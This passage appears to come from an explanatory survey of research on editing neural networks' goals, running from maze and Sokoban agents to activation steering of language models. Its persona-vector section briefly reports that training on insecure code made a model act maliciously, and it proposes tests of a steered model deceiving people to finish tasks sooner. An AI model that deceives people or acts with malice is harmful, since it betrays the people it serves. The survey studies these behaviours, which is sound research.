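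The team hypothesizes that the vector raises the priority of going to the corner. But the two mazes differ in whether a corridor exists, so the vector might instead make the network represent an open path to the corner. This would explain the asymmetry in the same way that Grietzer's suggestion does for the cheese, since removing a corridor that isn't there should change nothing. It would also leave the mouse's preferences unchanged. Nobody has tested this, and one result doesn't fit it neatly: a corner vector from a small maze, added in a larger one, attracted the mouse to the middle. This might be because the small maze's corner lies nearer the middle of the picture, in which case the vector represents a location and has little to do with corners as such.

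When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner.

Turner also repeated the cheese vector experiment on the other fourteen networks, after giving it an 80% chance of working on at least seven. It worked on almost all of them. The network trained with cheese only in the very corner never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress, and the one trained with cheese in a two-by-two region did so too rarely to give a clear result. The results make it unlikely that the first network was a fluke. However, all fifteen networks have the same design and learned the same game, and the same team ran both rounds of tests.

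### A goal, or a belief about where the cheese is

Mini and colleagues call what they found retargetable representations of a goal. In the comments on their original post, a reader asked why they treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might encode only the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. When somebody moves the cheese, that belief is the obvious thing that should change.

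One team member replied that changing the mouse's belief about where the cheese is located is one way of changing its motivation to seek cheese. By "motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a location that normally matches the cheese's, and channel 55 belongs to that part. They added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation, and that people will find this odd the first few times they see it.

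That may be so, but a belief also breaks down into simple operations. The evidence mostly favours the reader. When activations are swapped in from another maze, the mouse acts as if the cheese were where it is in that maze. It sometimes ignores the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and both happen more often when the location is far from its usual route. Real cheese attracts it more strongly than an edit does. This is what one would expect if the edit made the network represent cheese at the new location, but more weakly than it represents real cheese.

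You can make a thermostat keep a room cooler by turning down its dial or by taping something warm to its sensor. Only turning the dial changes the thermostat's target temperature, but both edits count under Flint's definition of retargetability, which considers only where the system ends up and how reliably it gets there.

Fooling a thermostat's sensor gives you as much control as turning its dial. The reader doubted this would hold for a cleverer agent. If the agent makes complicated plans, there may be no false belief that reliably makes it put the red balls in the blue basket or pet every cat in the building. The reader suspected some other part of such an agent might allow that kind of control, and would reserve the word "values" for that part. The team member agreed, and said retargeting the search in a very advanced AI didn't seem practical anyway. The project was more about learning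 how training shapes motivations.

Another reply from the team better supports their wording. Channels 42, 55 and 88 all encode the cheese's location, but each seems to start a slightly different computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Recording the location alone wouldn't require several channels. Still, on this account the motivation is in the computations that follow, which take the channels as input.

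In a maze, "goal" can mean the square to reach or the aim of reaching it. The eleven channels represent the square, and the experiments show that later layers will steer the mouse towards a different square if the channels mark one. The network therefore separates where to go from how to get there, which a table of stored moves doesn't do. But every edit to these channels worked by changing where the cheese appeared to be, and none gave the mouse something other than cheese to pursue.

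### Redirection without a search

Wentworth expected to find a retargetable goal at the input to a general-purpose search. This network can be partly redirected even though it probably doesn't do explicit search. When a reader asked whether a larger network with more training might learn a method such as A*, Turner thought this was "basically ruled out" unless the design changed a good deal, because deep convolutional networks are poorly suited to search. He didn't think the network was just too weak to do better. Langosco and colleagues had trained another with a quarter as many channels in each layer, and it also learned to get the cheese every time in training.

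A system can find its way to many targets without comparing plans. In a maze with no loops, suppose you block every dead-end square, meaning one with a single open neighbour, unless it holds the mouse or the target. This creates new dead ends, which you block in turn. When there are none left, the only open squares are those on the route. Each square needs to know only about its neighbours, which suits a convolutional network, and moving the target changes the route. Nobody has shown that the mouse's network works like this, and a fixed number of layers could carry out only a limited number of rounds. But the example shows why a successful redirection is weak evidence of a search that weighs up alternatives. (On Wentworth's broad definition, blocking dead ends might itself count as a search, though one that is useful only in mazes.)

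The reader also predicted that DreamerV3, a newer training method in which the agent learns a model of its surroundings, would produce a mouse that found the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and offered to bet on it at even odds. Turner said that would somewhat surprise him. They agreed that one could probably find a cheese vector in such an agent too and redirect the agent. If they are right, such redirection doesn't distinguish a mouse with several competing goals from one that pursues the cheese consistently.

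### An agent with keys to collect

The mouse has only cheese to look for, so the experiments couldn't show how a network chooses among several possible targets. A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, studied this with a game in which an agent collects a blue key, then a green one, then a red one. Each key opens a lock, and a gem is behind the last lock. The agent's network, which has five convolutional layers, is smaller than the mouse's and learned to win almost every time.

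The researcher then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one of the four objects in each arm. Although the agent could have gone straight to the gem, it took the blue key first in 93% of runs, evidently because it had always had to in training.

About halfway through, the mouse's network had channels devoted to the cheese. In this network, some channels in the first layer each picked out one kind of object, such as the blue key or the gem, but the later layers worked differently. When the researcher placed different objects at the end of the same corridor, the same channels in those layers responded to each, and their average activation rose and fell in much the same way as the agent approached (the correlations averaged 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another). What differed was the overall level. This suggested a very simple edit, which was to add the same number to every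 activation in a layer. In the last convolutional layer, the results were:

| Number added | Object the agent took first |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key in 93% of runs |
| +4.8 | Green key in 94% of runs |
| −5.8 | Red key in 52% of runs |

The agent could still find its way, although it more often collected nothing when the offset was extreme. Offsets redirected it far better than the other methods the researcher tried, including steering vectors like those Mini and colleagues had used on the mouse. The earlier findings therefore carried over only in part. The second agent could also be redirected, but the method that had worked on the first agent did poorly.

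An offset is a tiny edit in that it is a single number, but the researcher found the useful values by trying a range of them, and admits that it is hard to know in advance which value will lead to which object. A tester who had to name the new target beforehand would therefore have had little basis for choosing an offset. The red key was the agent's most frequent choice at −5.8 in the last convolutional layer, but in an earlier layer the best offset for it was +0.30, which worked 75% of the time. The gem was hardest to select in the last convolutional layer, where offsets led the agent to it in at most 3% of runs, and easiest in the first, where they did so in up to 50%.

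### Why adding one number might work

The thesis offers an explanation based on how activations change during a normal game. At the start, large parts of the map have strongly negative values, which mark places the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, nearby values rise to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the beginning of a game to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number everywhere therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the agent already has the blue key and needs the green one.

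If this is right, the offset makes the agent act as though it had already collected the blue key, rather than making it prefer green keys to blue. That would be another change to something like a belief. The agent would still be following the same sequence, but at the wrong step.

The explanation fits the results from the earlier layer better than those from the last convolutional layer. Larger offsets should imitate still later stages, so the red key should follow the green one, and then the gem. This is roughly what happened in the earlier layer, where the red key peaked at +0.30 and the gem appeared most often at +0.40, though only in 12% of runs. In the last convolutional layer, the red key came from a negative offset, which should imitate an earlier stage, but no stage comes before the blue key. The researcher is unsure why this happened and speculates about some kind of wraparound effect.

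To test the role of the negative regions more directly, the researcher set the activations to zero in three of the cross's four arms, which should remove any sign of something to fetch there. The agent went to the remaining arm in 100% of tests, although the other three were still open. These activations are sometimes zero in ordinary games, so the result doesn't depend on forcing the network into an unusual state. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect.

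When the researcher shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the arms with zeroed activations, whatever they contained. The edit can therefore keep the agent out of the left arm, but it can't make the agent fetch the green key regardless of which arm holds it. The cross is also an easy test of competence, since an agent that has ruled out three arms only has to walk down the fourth.

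The researcher also tried more selective edits, setting a single channel to a chosen value at a single place, as Mini and colleagues had done with channel 55. Some of these edits drew the agent towards particular objects, and different values in the same channel drew it towards different ones. But most of the successful values were well above the channel's 99.9th percentile in normal play. The network's orderly response to such values is evidence about its weights, but it may never choose a key by that route when nobody is editing it.

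## Networks that plan: changing the plan and changing the goal

Edits partly redirected both maze agents, but nobody has shown that either agent plans its moves, and Wentworth's proposal requires a network that plans. The best-studied candidate plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player wins by pushing a box onto every marked square in a small grid with walls. The usual version has four boxes and four marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

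The network follows a design that DeepMind researchers published in 2019. It carries information from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move. It was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game or planning method, yet it behaves as if it plans ahead. For example, it solves more puzzles if it processes the opening position several times before its first move.

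### A plan that can be read square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either prediction could be "never". Each probe was given only one layer's 32 activations for that square, and it did far better than a probe given the board itself.

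The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to marked squares. The routes grow while the network runs, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, until they meet. They also change. In one puzzle, the arrows for one box first pointed down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box. A few passes later, the arrows followed a longer route.

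Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They didn't need probes. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, they could read the plan directly: a high value at some square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. The network builds the plan roughly as follows:

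1. Filters that respond to the picture start short path segments beside the boxes and the marked squares.
2. Other filters extend each segment a square at a time, preferring to go straight on and turning when they can't.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a segment and erase it, so that another route can grow.
4. Where two segments disagree about which way to push a box, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

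To test the third step, they made the negative values at some wall squares positive, and the network drew a route through the wall. They also wiped what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, which cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference. Four networks they trained separately had the same main structures.

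### Another route to the same end

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, in which the unedited agent takes the short route. In half of them the choice was about where the agent walks, and in the other half about where it pushes a box. The edit added the probe's vector for "never" at squares along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the agent went the long way and still solved the puzzle. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes. There were 200 puzzles of each kind:

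| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, though their success varied widely from one set to another. They probably did well because these puzzles have only two routes, so any edit that spoils the short one leaves the agent with the long one. The trained vectors also worked less well without the "never" part, especially for the agent's own path. Some of the effect is therefore closer to blocking a route than to giving the agent a new one, although a planner should find another route when one is blocked.

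Another set of puzzles gives more convincing evidence, because the edit improved the agent's play. Each puzzle has a box next to a marked square at the mouth of a corridor. If the agent pushes the box onto the square right away, it seals the corridor before dealing with another box at the far end. The agent makes this mistake every time unless it gets extra time to think. Bush and colleagues added one piece of the missing plan, such as an arrow showing the agent stepping into the corridor, and the agent could then solve puzzles it had always failed. The edit replaced the extra thinking, and the agent used the result for its usual purpose.

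Taufeeque and colleagues tested single moves. Over 10,000 moves, editing the box channels produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, and editing the agent channels did so 53.2% of the time. Edits based on probes succeeded 82.5% and 20.7% of the time, respectively. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan, the danger Makelov and colleagues warned about. Editing the last channels before the output succeeded 99.7% of the time, but this is close to overwriting the move itself, so it provides little evidence about planning.

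All these edits changed the agent's plan for solving the puzzle but not its goal. One way to tell whether an edit has changed the plan or the goal is to put an obstacle in the new route. The agent should then find another way to its original goal if only the plan has changed, or to the new goal if the goal has changed.

### A different marked square

Sending a box to a different marked square would be a bigger change, and the network often does this without being edited. When its early plan sends two boxes to the same marked square, it usually reassigns one of them. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, one box could reach only the left-most marked square, and the network rerouted a competing box elsewhere.

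It is less clear whether an edit can do this reliably. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier paper from Taufeeque's group, reports that edits can lock the network into one of two equally valued plans. If the two plans end at different marked squares, such an edit would reassign a box. But the two later papers report success rates for longer routes and single moves, and neither kind of test measures how often a box ends up on a different marked square.

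Even a perfect score would show only that the network accepts new subgoals. The agent was trained to fill all four marked squares, with any box on any square, so sending a box to a different marked square still serves that goal.

### A new end

None of the Sokoban experiments made the agent pursue something it was never trained to pursue, and it is unclear what part of the network one would edit to do that. Eight of the network's channels mostly record where the marked squares are. Taufeeque and colleagues didn't include these channels when they tested redirecting the agent's moves, but an experimenter could try writing a false marked square into them. If the agent then pushed a box onto bare floor, it would resemble the mouse following a patch of activation to a place with no cheese. The network would represent a marked square in the wrong place, but its goal would not have changed.

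An engineer could go further and rewrite the first filters so that routes grew backwards from blue squares instead of the red ones that mark where boxes belong. But this would have the same effect as painting the blue squares red before the network saw them. It is like giving a heat-seeking missile a different sensor. The planner can plan for any arrangement of marked squares, but the kind of thing it plans towards is built into the filters that start the routes.

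Bush and colleagues found a neat sign of this when they gave the network puzzles with no agent in them. It still drew routes from the boxes to the marked squares, although nothing could push the boxes. (In some of these puzzles, it later lost the plan again, and they don't know why.)

The network's preference for short routes is built in too. The network favours whichever route joins up first, which is usually a short one because short routes take less time to grow. During training, the agent lost a tenth of a point for each step, which could have led the network to keep some measure of length. Taufeeque and colleagues checked by starting it off with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one. When they left the long route three squares short and the short route two, it chose the short one. A tester can give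 a particular route a head start, but there is no stored preference for short routes to replace.

A small edit improves the network's competence without changing its target, which is the reverse of retargeting. The network learned on 10-by-10 boards, and on much bigger ones its routes fade before they meet. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve one maze-like puzzle at 40 by 40, whereas it had previously failed at 30 by 30.

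Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer (a trained system that runs its own optimisation) and say that it settles whether such agents exist. They also identify its value function, the part that rates options, but this consists of the same activations that hold the plan. A strong activation at a square both records a push and helps the network select that push over the alternatives. Their talk slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call it "sort of a value function", which seems about right. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, an earlier post about the project, the team was also unsure whether the network would behave like a utility maximiser.

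The network plans, but its goal isn't separate from its planning in the way Wentworth's proposal requires. FAR.AI, the organisation behind this work, said in its 2024 version of *Pacing Outside the Box* that it eventually wanted to modify the goals of such networks as well as understand them. Sokoban may be the wrong environment for trying this. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* calls retargeting infeasible there, and the game offers only one goal worth pursuing.

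### Chess and mazes

Chess has the same limitation, since a chess network has only ever played to win. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead, even when run without the engine's search. In positions where the network found a single best line, a probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the activations on the squares of those future moves also had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose.

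Later work complicates this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that it considers alternative lines. But how the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, roughly the network's default estimates of which moves are good, can override the look-ahead. If so, even an edit that perfectly redirected a network's look-ahead might not change its moves.

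Mazes are more promising because the destination differs from one maze to the next. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes written out as text. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* reports that they could reconstruct a whole maze from the activations at a single position in the text. Their poster on the work, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, lists as a next step finding out whether they could "retarget the model to act sensibly with respect to different goals".

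That question still seems to be open. The follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), edited the model's representation of which squares were connected and found that adding a connection worked more consistently than removing one. These edits change the model's map but not its destination. A different maze network, described in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, learned to block dead ends and can find a path between any two points. The write-up says the network is technically a learned optimizer, but that its range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems.

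### Attempts to change the goal itself

The most direct attempt is in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights, played Craftax, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The researcher chose the game because it rewards many achievements, which might encourage the agent to develop a planner that accepts different targets.

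Probes on the agent's activations predicted which of several candidate goals it was pursuing, but probes on the game's own description of the scene did just as well. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors didn't make it pursue other goals. The researcher therefore trained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as hunting cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original to do as well as the copy on the new task.

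The retargetability test requires a small edit, and this one changed only 1% of the weights, but the researcher had to train the agent on each new task before knowing which weights to transplant. In the ordinary game, the agent already earned rewards for most of these tasks. Different tasks involved different sets of weights, and the researcher found no common place to put a new target. The write-up suggests that the transplants strengthened existing reflexes, such as going for coal when the agent sees some.

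*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a cleaner experiment that had not reached the editing stage. An agent in a tiny room was trained to pick up a purple key, then a blue one, then purple again, switching every 15 rounds of practice. At first it needed more than 15 rounds to learn either task well. Later it could switch within 15, for all ten random starting points the researcher tried. The researcher takes this as a hint that the network has a separate part for the goal. It might equally mean that the network keeps its skill at finding and picking up keys, and relearns the rest each time. The researcher planned to edit the agent so that it fetched a yellow key, which it had never been trained to do. If that worked, it would be the kind of result missing from the Sokoban work.

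Engineers can build a planner with a replaceable target. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026), a robotics paper, describes a family of controllers that take the desired outcome as an input, often as a picture of the end state. But a planner can accept a new target and still fail to reach it. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that a planner that scores its options by their distance from the goal can get stuck even if its predictions are perfect. Giving the same planners a nearer target first let them reach goals they had otherwise missed. An edit to a *learned* planner might fail for the same reason.

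### A search without a replaceable goal

The Sokoban network is good evidence for Wentworth's claim that capable networks contain a search, at least on his broad definition. Training produced a planner that nobody designed, and it still works with extra boxes and with walls that appear halfway through a puzzle. The evidence is mixed for his claim that such a search takes its target as an input. The network takes the target locations for the boxes as input, but not the aim of getting boxes onto marked squares. This is close to what Shah predicted for a system trained towards a single goal.

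The Craftax result counts against Wentworth a little more, because that agent had many things to do. But it is a small network, and the researcher tried only a few methods. The game may also have made a stored goal unnecessary, because the surroundings and the inventory often show what to do next. That is also why the probes that read the scene did so well. A better test would tell the agent at the start which key to fetch and then give it no reminder. The agent would have to store that goal somewhere, and a tester could try to overwrite it.

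## Steering language models

Unlike the Craftax agent, a language model can switch tasks when you describe a new one in words. If you ask it to translate a letter into French, then ask it to correct the letter's spelling instead, it does the second task as readily as the first. This requires changing only a few words of the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers.

### Prompts

A prompt is an input, like a number typed into a pocket calculator, so changing it isn't strictly internal retargeting. But unlike a calculator, a prompted language model sometimes works towards its target from different starting points. Arghal and colleagues gave their agent its goal as a symbol in a text grid. Swapping the goal with the agent's starting square, which moves only two symbols, didn't significantly change any of their performance measures. In mazes where a locked door blocked the route, the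 agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time.

The agent didn't treat the key purely as a means, though. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.

These results show flexible competence, but they leave open whether the model has a final goal behind its tasks. Its final goal might be to do what the prompt asks, which would make each task a subgoal. It might have some other final goal that following prompts serves. Or it might have no final goal and have only learned how text that begins with a certain request usually continues. In all three cases, the model would translate the letter and then correct its spelling.

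Refusals suggest that the prompt doesn't fully determine a model's behaviour. When Thorstad told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer, it still refused to give everyone tumours. But a refusal could also be a learned response to a certain kind of prompt. A tester can investigate further by keeping the prompt the same and changing what happens inside the model.

### Changing the tone

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early edit of this kind by a team that included Turner, who supervised the work on the maze-solving mouse. In one example, the team subtracted a model's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by 5 and added the result at layer 6 while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are the best person in my life".

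The model could still write grammatical English, but the sentence no longer made much sense. A writer who wanted to express love after that opening could have written, for example, "I hate you because you make it so hard to leave". The steered model continued as if the opening weren't there. Its new target, if it had one, was also vague, since almost any affectionate sentence would have met it. The edit resembles the push that sends a mouse up and to the right regardless of what is in the way.

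Average results can hide how often such edits fail. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering increased the model's average preference for the intended answers, but 29% to 43% of samples moved in the opposite direction. On the six datasets where steering worked worst, about half of the samples did. If a vector raises the preference for the intended answer by two points on 60% of samples and lowers it by one point on the other 40%, the average still rises by 0.8 points.

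*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Tan and colleagues, who traced part of this problem to the models' preferences for particular answers, such as "A" over "B". They also found that vectors carried over to new prompts best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. That is discouraging for retargeting, which has to direct a system towards something it wasn't already pursuing.

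Prompting is usually better than steering at giving a model a specific target. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares the two at three levels of detail. Steering could match or beat prompting when the desired behaviour was broad, but it fell further behind as the behaviour became more specific. Heyman and Vandeputte offer a possible reason in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). They found that a prompt strongly changes the activations for some words and barely affects others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. A steering method they trained to imitate this pattern outperformed the existing ones.

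### Pushing the answer or changing the computation

Even a reliable edit may only make a certain answer more likely. Suppose a model tracks a coin that each move either turns over or leaves alone. The model has just written "heads", and a tester edits the activations behind that word to represent tails. If the model computes its next answer from the edited value, it will write "tails" if the next move leaves the coin alone and "heads" if the next move turns it over. An edit that only made "tails" more likely would produce "tails" in both cases.

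Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran a more complicated version of this test. They trained language models to track a position through a series of moves and write it down after each one. Part of the position depended on the order of the moves. When they edited the activations for that part, the model's next answer followed from the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. Changing the next move also changed the answer correctly, so the edit had given the model a new value to work from.

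They then tested function vectors, a common kind of steering vector that captures a task such as translating English into Spanish. They gave a Llama model ten translation examples with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer showed the task, and added the vector. They also tested a Qwen model on changing verbs from the present to the past tense. As a benchmark, they copied activations from a prompt with correct examples into every layer from the edited one onwards.

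| | Llama (translation) | Qwen (past tense) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector's size compared with the natural change | 26 times | 77 times |
| Share of the benchmark effect | 82% | 54% |
| Share when scaled down to natural size | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The natural change is how much the activations at that layer differ between prompts with correct and shuffled examples. Copying the natural activations at that layer alone also did almost nothing. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same size, including one for a different task, worked about as well as the intended one or better. The edit to Qwen thus fails a basic control that the edit to Llama passes.

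Shih and colleagues show that an edit can make a model start translating even when its effect at the edited layer looks very different from that of correct examples. They tested only one task and one layer in each model, and they chose settings where steering was effective, so their results don't rule out that steering vectors sometimes set a target.

### Changing a planned word

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a clearer example of a target inside a language model. They gave their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used an automatic method to break the model's activations into features, which are patterns that people can often match to a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

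The researchers suppressed those features and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This made the model much more likely to end the line with "green", but only when they made the edit at the line break. They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model write the whole second line. The line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

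A single word is a much more specific target than an affectionate tone, and the model had to write a suitable line to reach it. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the unedited model wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". It wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was inserted, and "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was inserted. Both lines lead naturally to the new word, so the edit did more than make the model output that word.

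But neither "rabbit" nor "green" rhymes with "light". The planned word is a subgoal, which the model normally chooses to make the couplet rhyme. A system that kept checking its subgoals against the larger goal would have looked for another word. Haiku wrote towards the new word anyway. Perhaps the edit was too strong for the rest of the model to correct, or perhaps the model doesn't recheck a word once it has chosen it.

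Planning of this kind may also be limited. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits like Haiku's in other language models. But *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, under which the planned word must also affect the words before it, as when a model writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant". Some models did this in simple sentences. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

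### Changing a step in the reasoning

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) replaced a planned word with another that also rhymed. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 was going to end the next line with "coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light" inside the model, it wrote "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

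For each word in the model's vocabulary, researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. To replace one concept with another, they swapped the strengths of the two concepts' directions and left the rest of the activations unchanged.

These swaps also redirect reasoning that the model doesn't write out. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. In 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the new concept to work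 out its answer, though the researchers had worried that the direction for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6".

One swap could also redirect several calculations. When "China" replaced "France", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But swaps produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling their strength raised this to 101.

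Most of these edits change something like a belief. The model that answers 6 is still trying to answer the question about legs, but it has the wrong animal. Another experiment comes closer to changing an aim. The prompt listed the model's past choices between A and B, ending with A, and described the model as happy or sad about the outcome. The model chose A again after a happy outcome and switched to B after a sad one. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for repeating and switching, it did the opposite. The swap reversed the model's plan, but it doesn't show that the model had come to prefer sad outcomes.

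The swaps also left some behaviour unchanged. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was answering questions about a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If a goal mainly influenced well-practised behaviour like continuing a passage, a swap might change what the model said about the goal without changing what it did.

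### Changing a trait

Also in 2025, researchers introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for personality traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training language models, explains that finding one requires only a written description of the trait. The model produces one set of responses that express the trait and another that suppress it, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets.

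Steering with the "evil" vector sounds closest to editing a final goal. *Steering at the Source* (2026) includes "prioritizing the destruction or torment of humans above all other goals" in its description of evil. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors affect a model's behaviour in almost every context. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, apparently because this shifts its activations in the "evil" direction. Subtracting the vector suppresses the malicious behaviour.

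A model could make cruel remarks in every conversation without working towards any particular harm, so a trait that appears everywhere isn't necessarily a target. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts evil responses into four kinds: harm as a means to something else, harm for pleasure, harm in the name of a moral ideal, and attacks on people who have challenged the speaker. Harm is a subgoal in the first kind and a final goal in the second. A tester could distinguish these two with a version of the devaluation test. The tester would give the steered model a task that it could finish sooner by deceiving someone, then remove that advantage. A model that deceived people only as a means should then stop deceiving them.

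Testers would also have to put an obstacle in the model's way, such as blocking its first attempt to cause harm, and see whether it tries another way. A malicious tone in a single reply can't show whether the model would keep trying. *Steering at the Source* also defines a "loser" persona that gives up easily, and a vector for that trait would presumably change how hard the model works at its task without giving it a new task.

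*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures. As the steering got stronger, the model expressed a trait more at first, then less.

### Redirecting an agent

It is easier to distinguish a new target from a new way of talking when an agent acts over many steps. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, the model Arghal and colleagues used, in a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal square. The model reasons in writing before each move. They interrupted this reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

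When reasoning from one decision was transplanted into another, the model's move tended to follow the transplanted text. Editing the model's activations during its reasoning was much less effective, even when probes could easily read information about the task from those activations.

Even the edits to the reasoning changed only the next move. The model rereads the whole grid before every move, with no record of its earlier moves, and finds the goal square where it was before. To change the agent's target for the rest of the run, a tester would have to change what the model reads or edit how it represents the goal at every step.

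Editing the model's beliefs might not change its behaviour either. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path but then chose to move into the wall.

### Returning to the task

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model sometimes returns to its original task while it is still being steered. This would be unlikely if steering had replaced the task. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while boosting a feature for an unrelated topic. They chose the strength of each boost so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average, as judged by another language model.

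In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though it also brought in a law from optics. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and no model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

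These returns are rare, but the other 96% of responses don't show that steering replaced the task, because the judge counted only explicit restarts and a strong boost can make a model incoherent. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to get back on track after going off topic, the rate of successful restarts rose to 14.8%.

The model may correct itself simply because what it has written doesn't answer the question. To test this, the researchers turned steering off and had the model continue the off-topic beginnings of steered responses. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matching tests with steering. About 95% of the corrections made without steering improved the answer, compared with about half of those made with steering. Off-topic text alone is therefore sometimes enough to trigger a correction, and steering makes correction less likely and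 less effective.

McKenzie and colleagues then asked why the model stays on topic after a restart. On a different scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no on-topic text before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 when the model wrote it after correcting itself. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. Some of the rest may come from selection, because they chose the self-corrected responses for having improved. They also found 26 features that seem to help with restarting. Switching these off reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, but switching off similar random features did not reduce them.

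The model probably returned to the task because the task was still available in the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues boosted the unrelated feature only while the model was writing its answer. This left the activations for the question unedited, and the model can use those throughout its answer.

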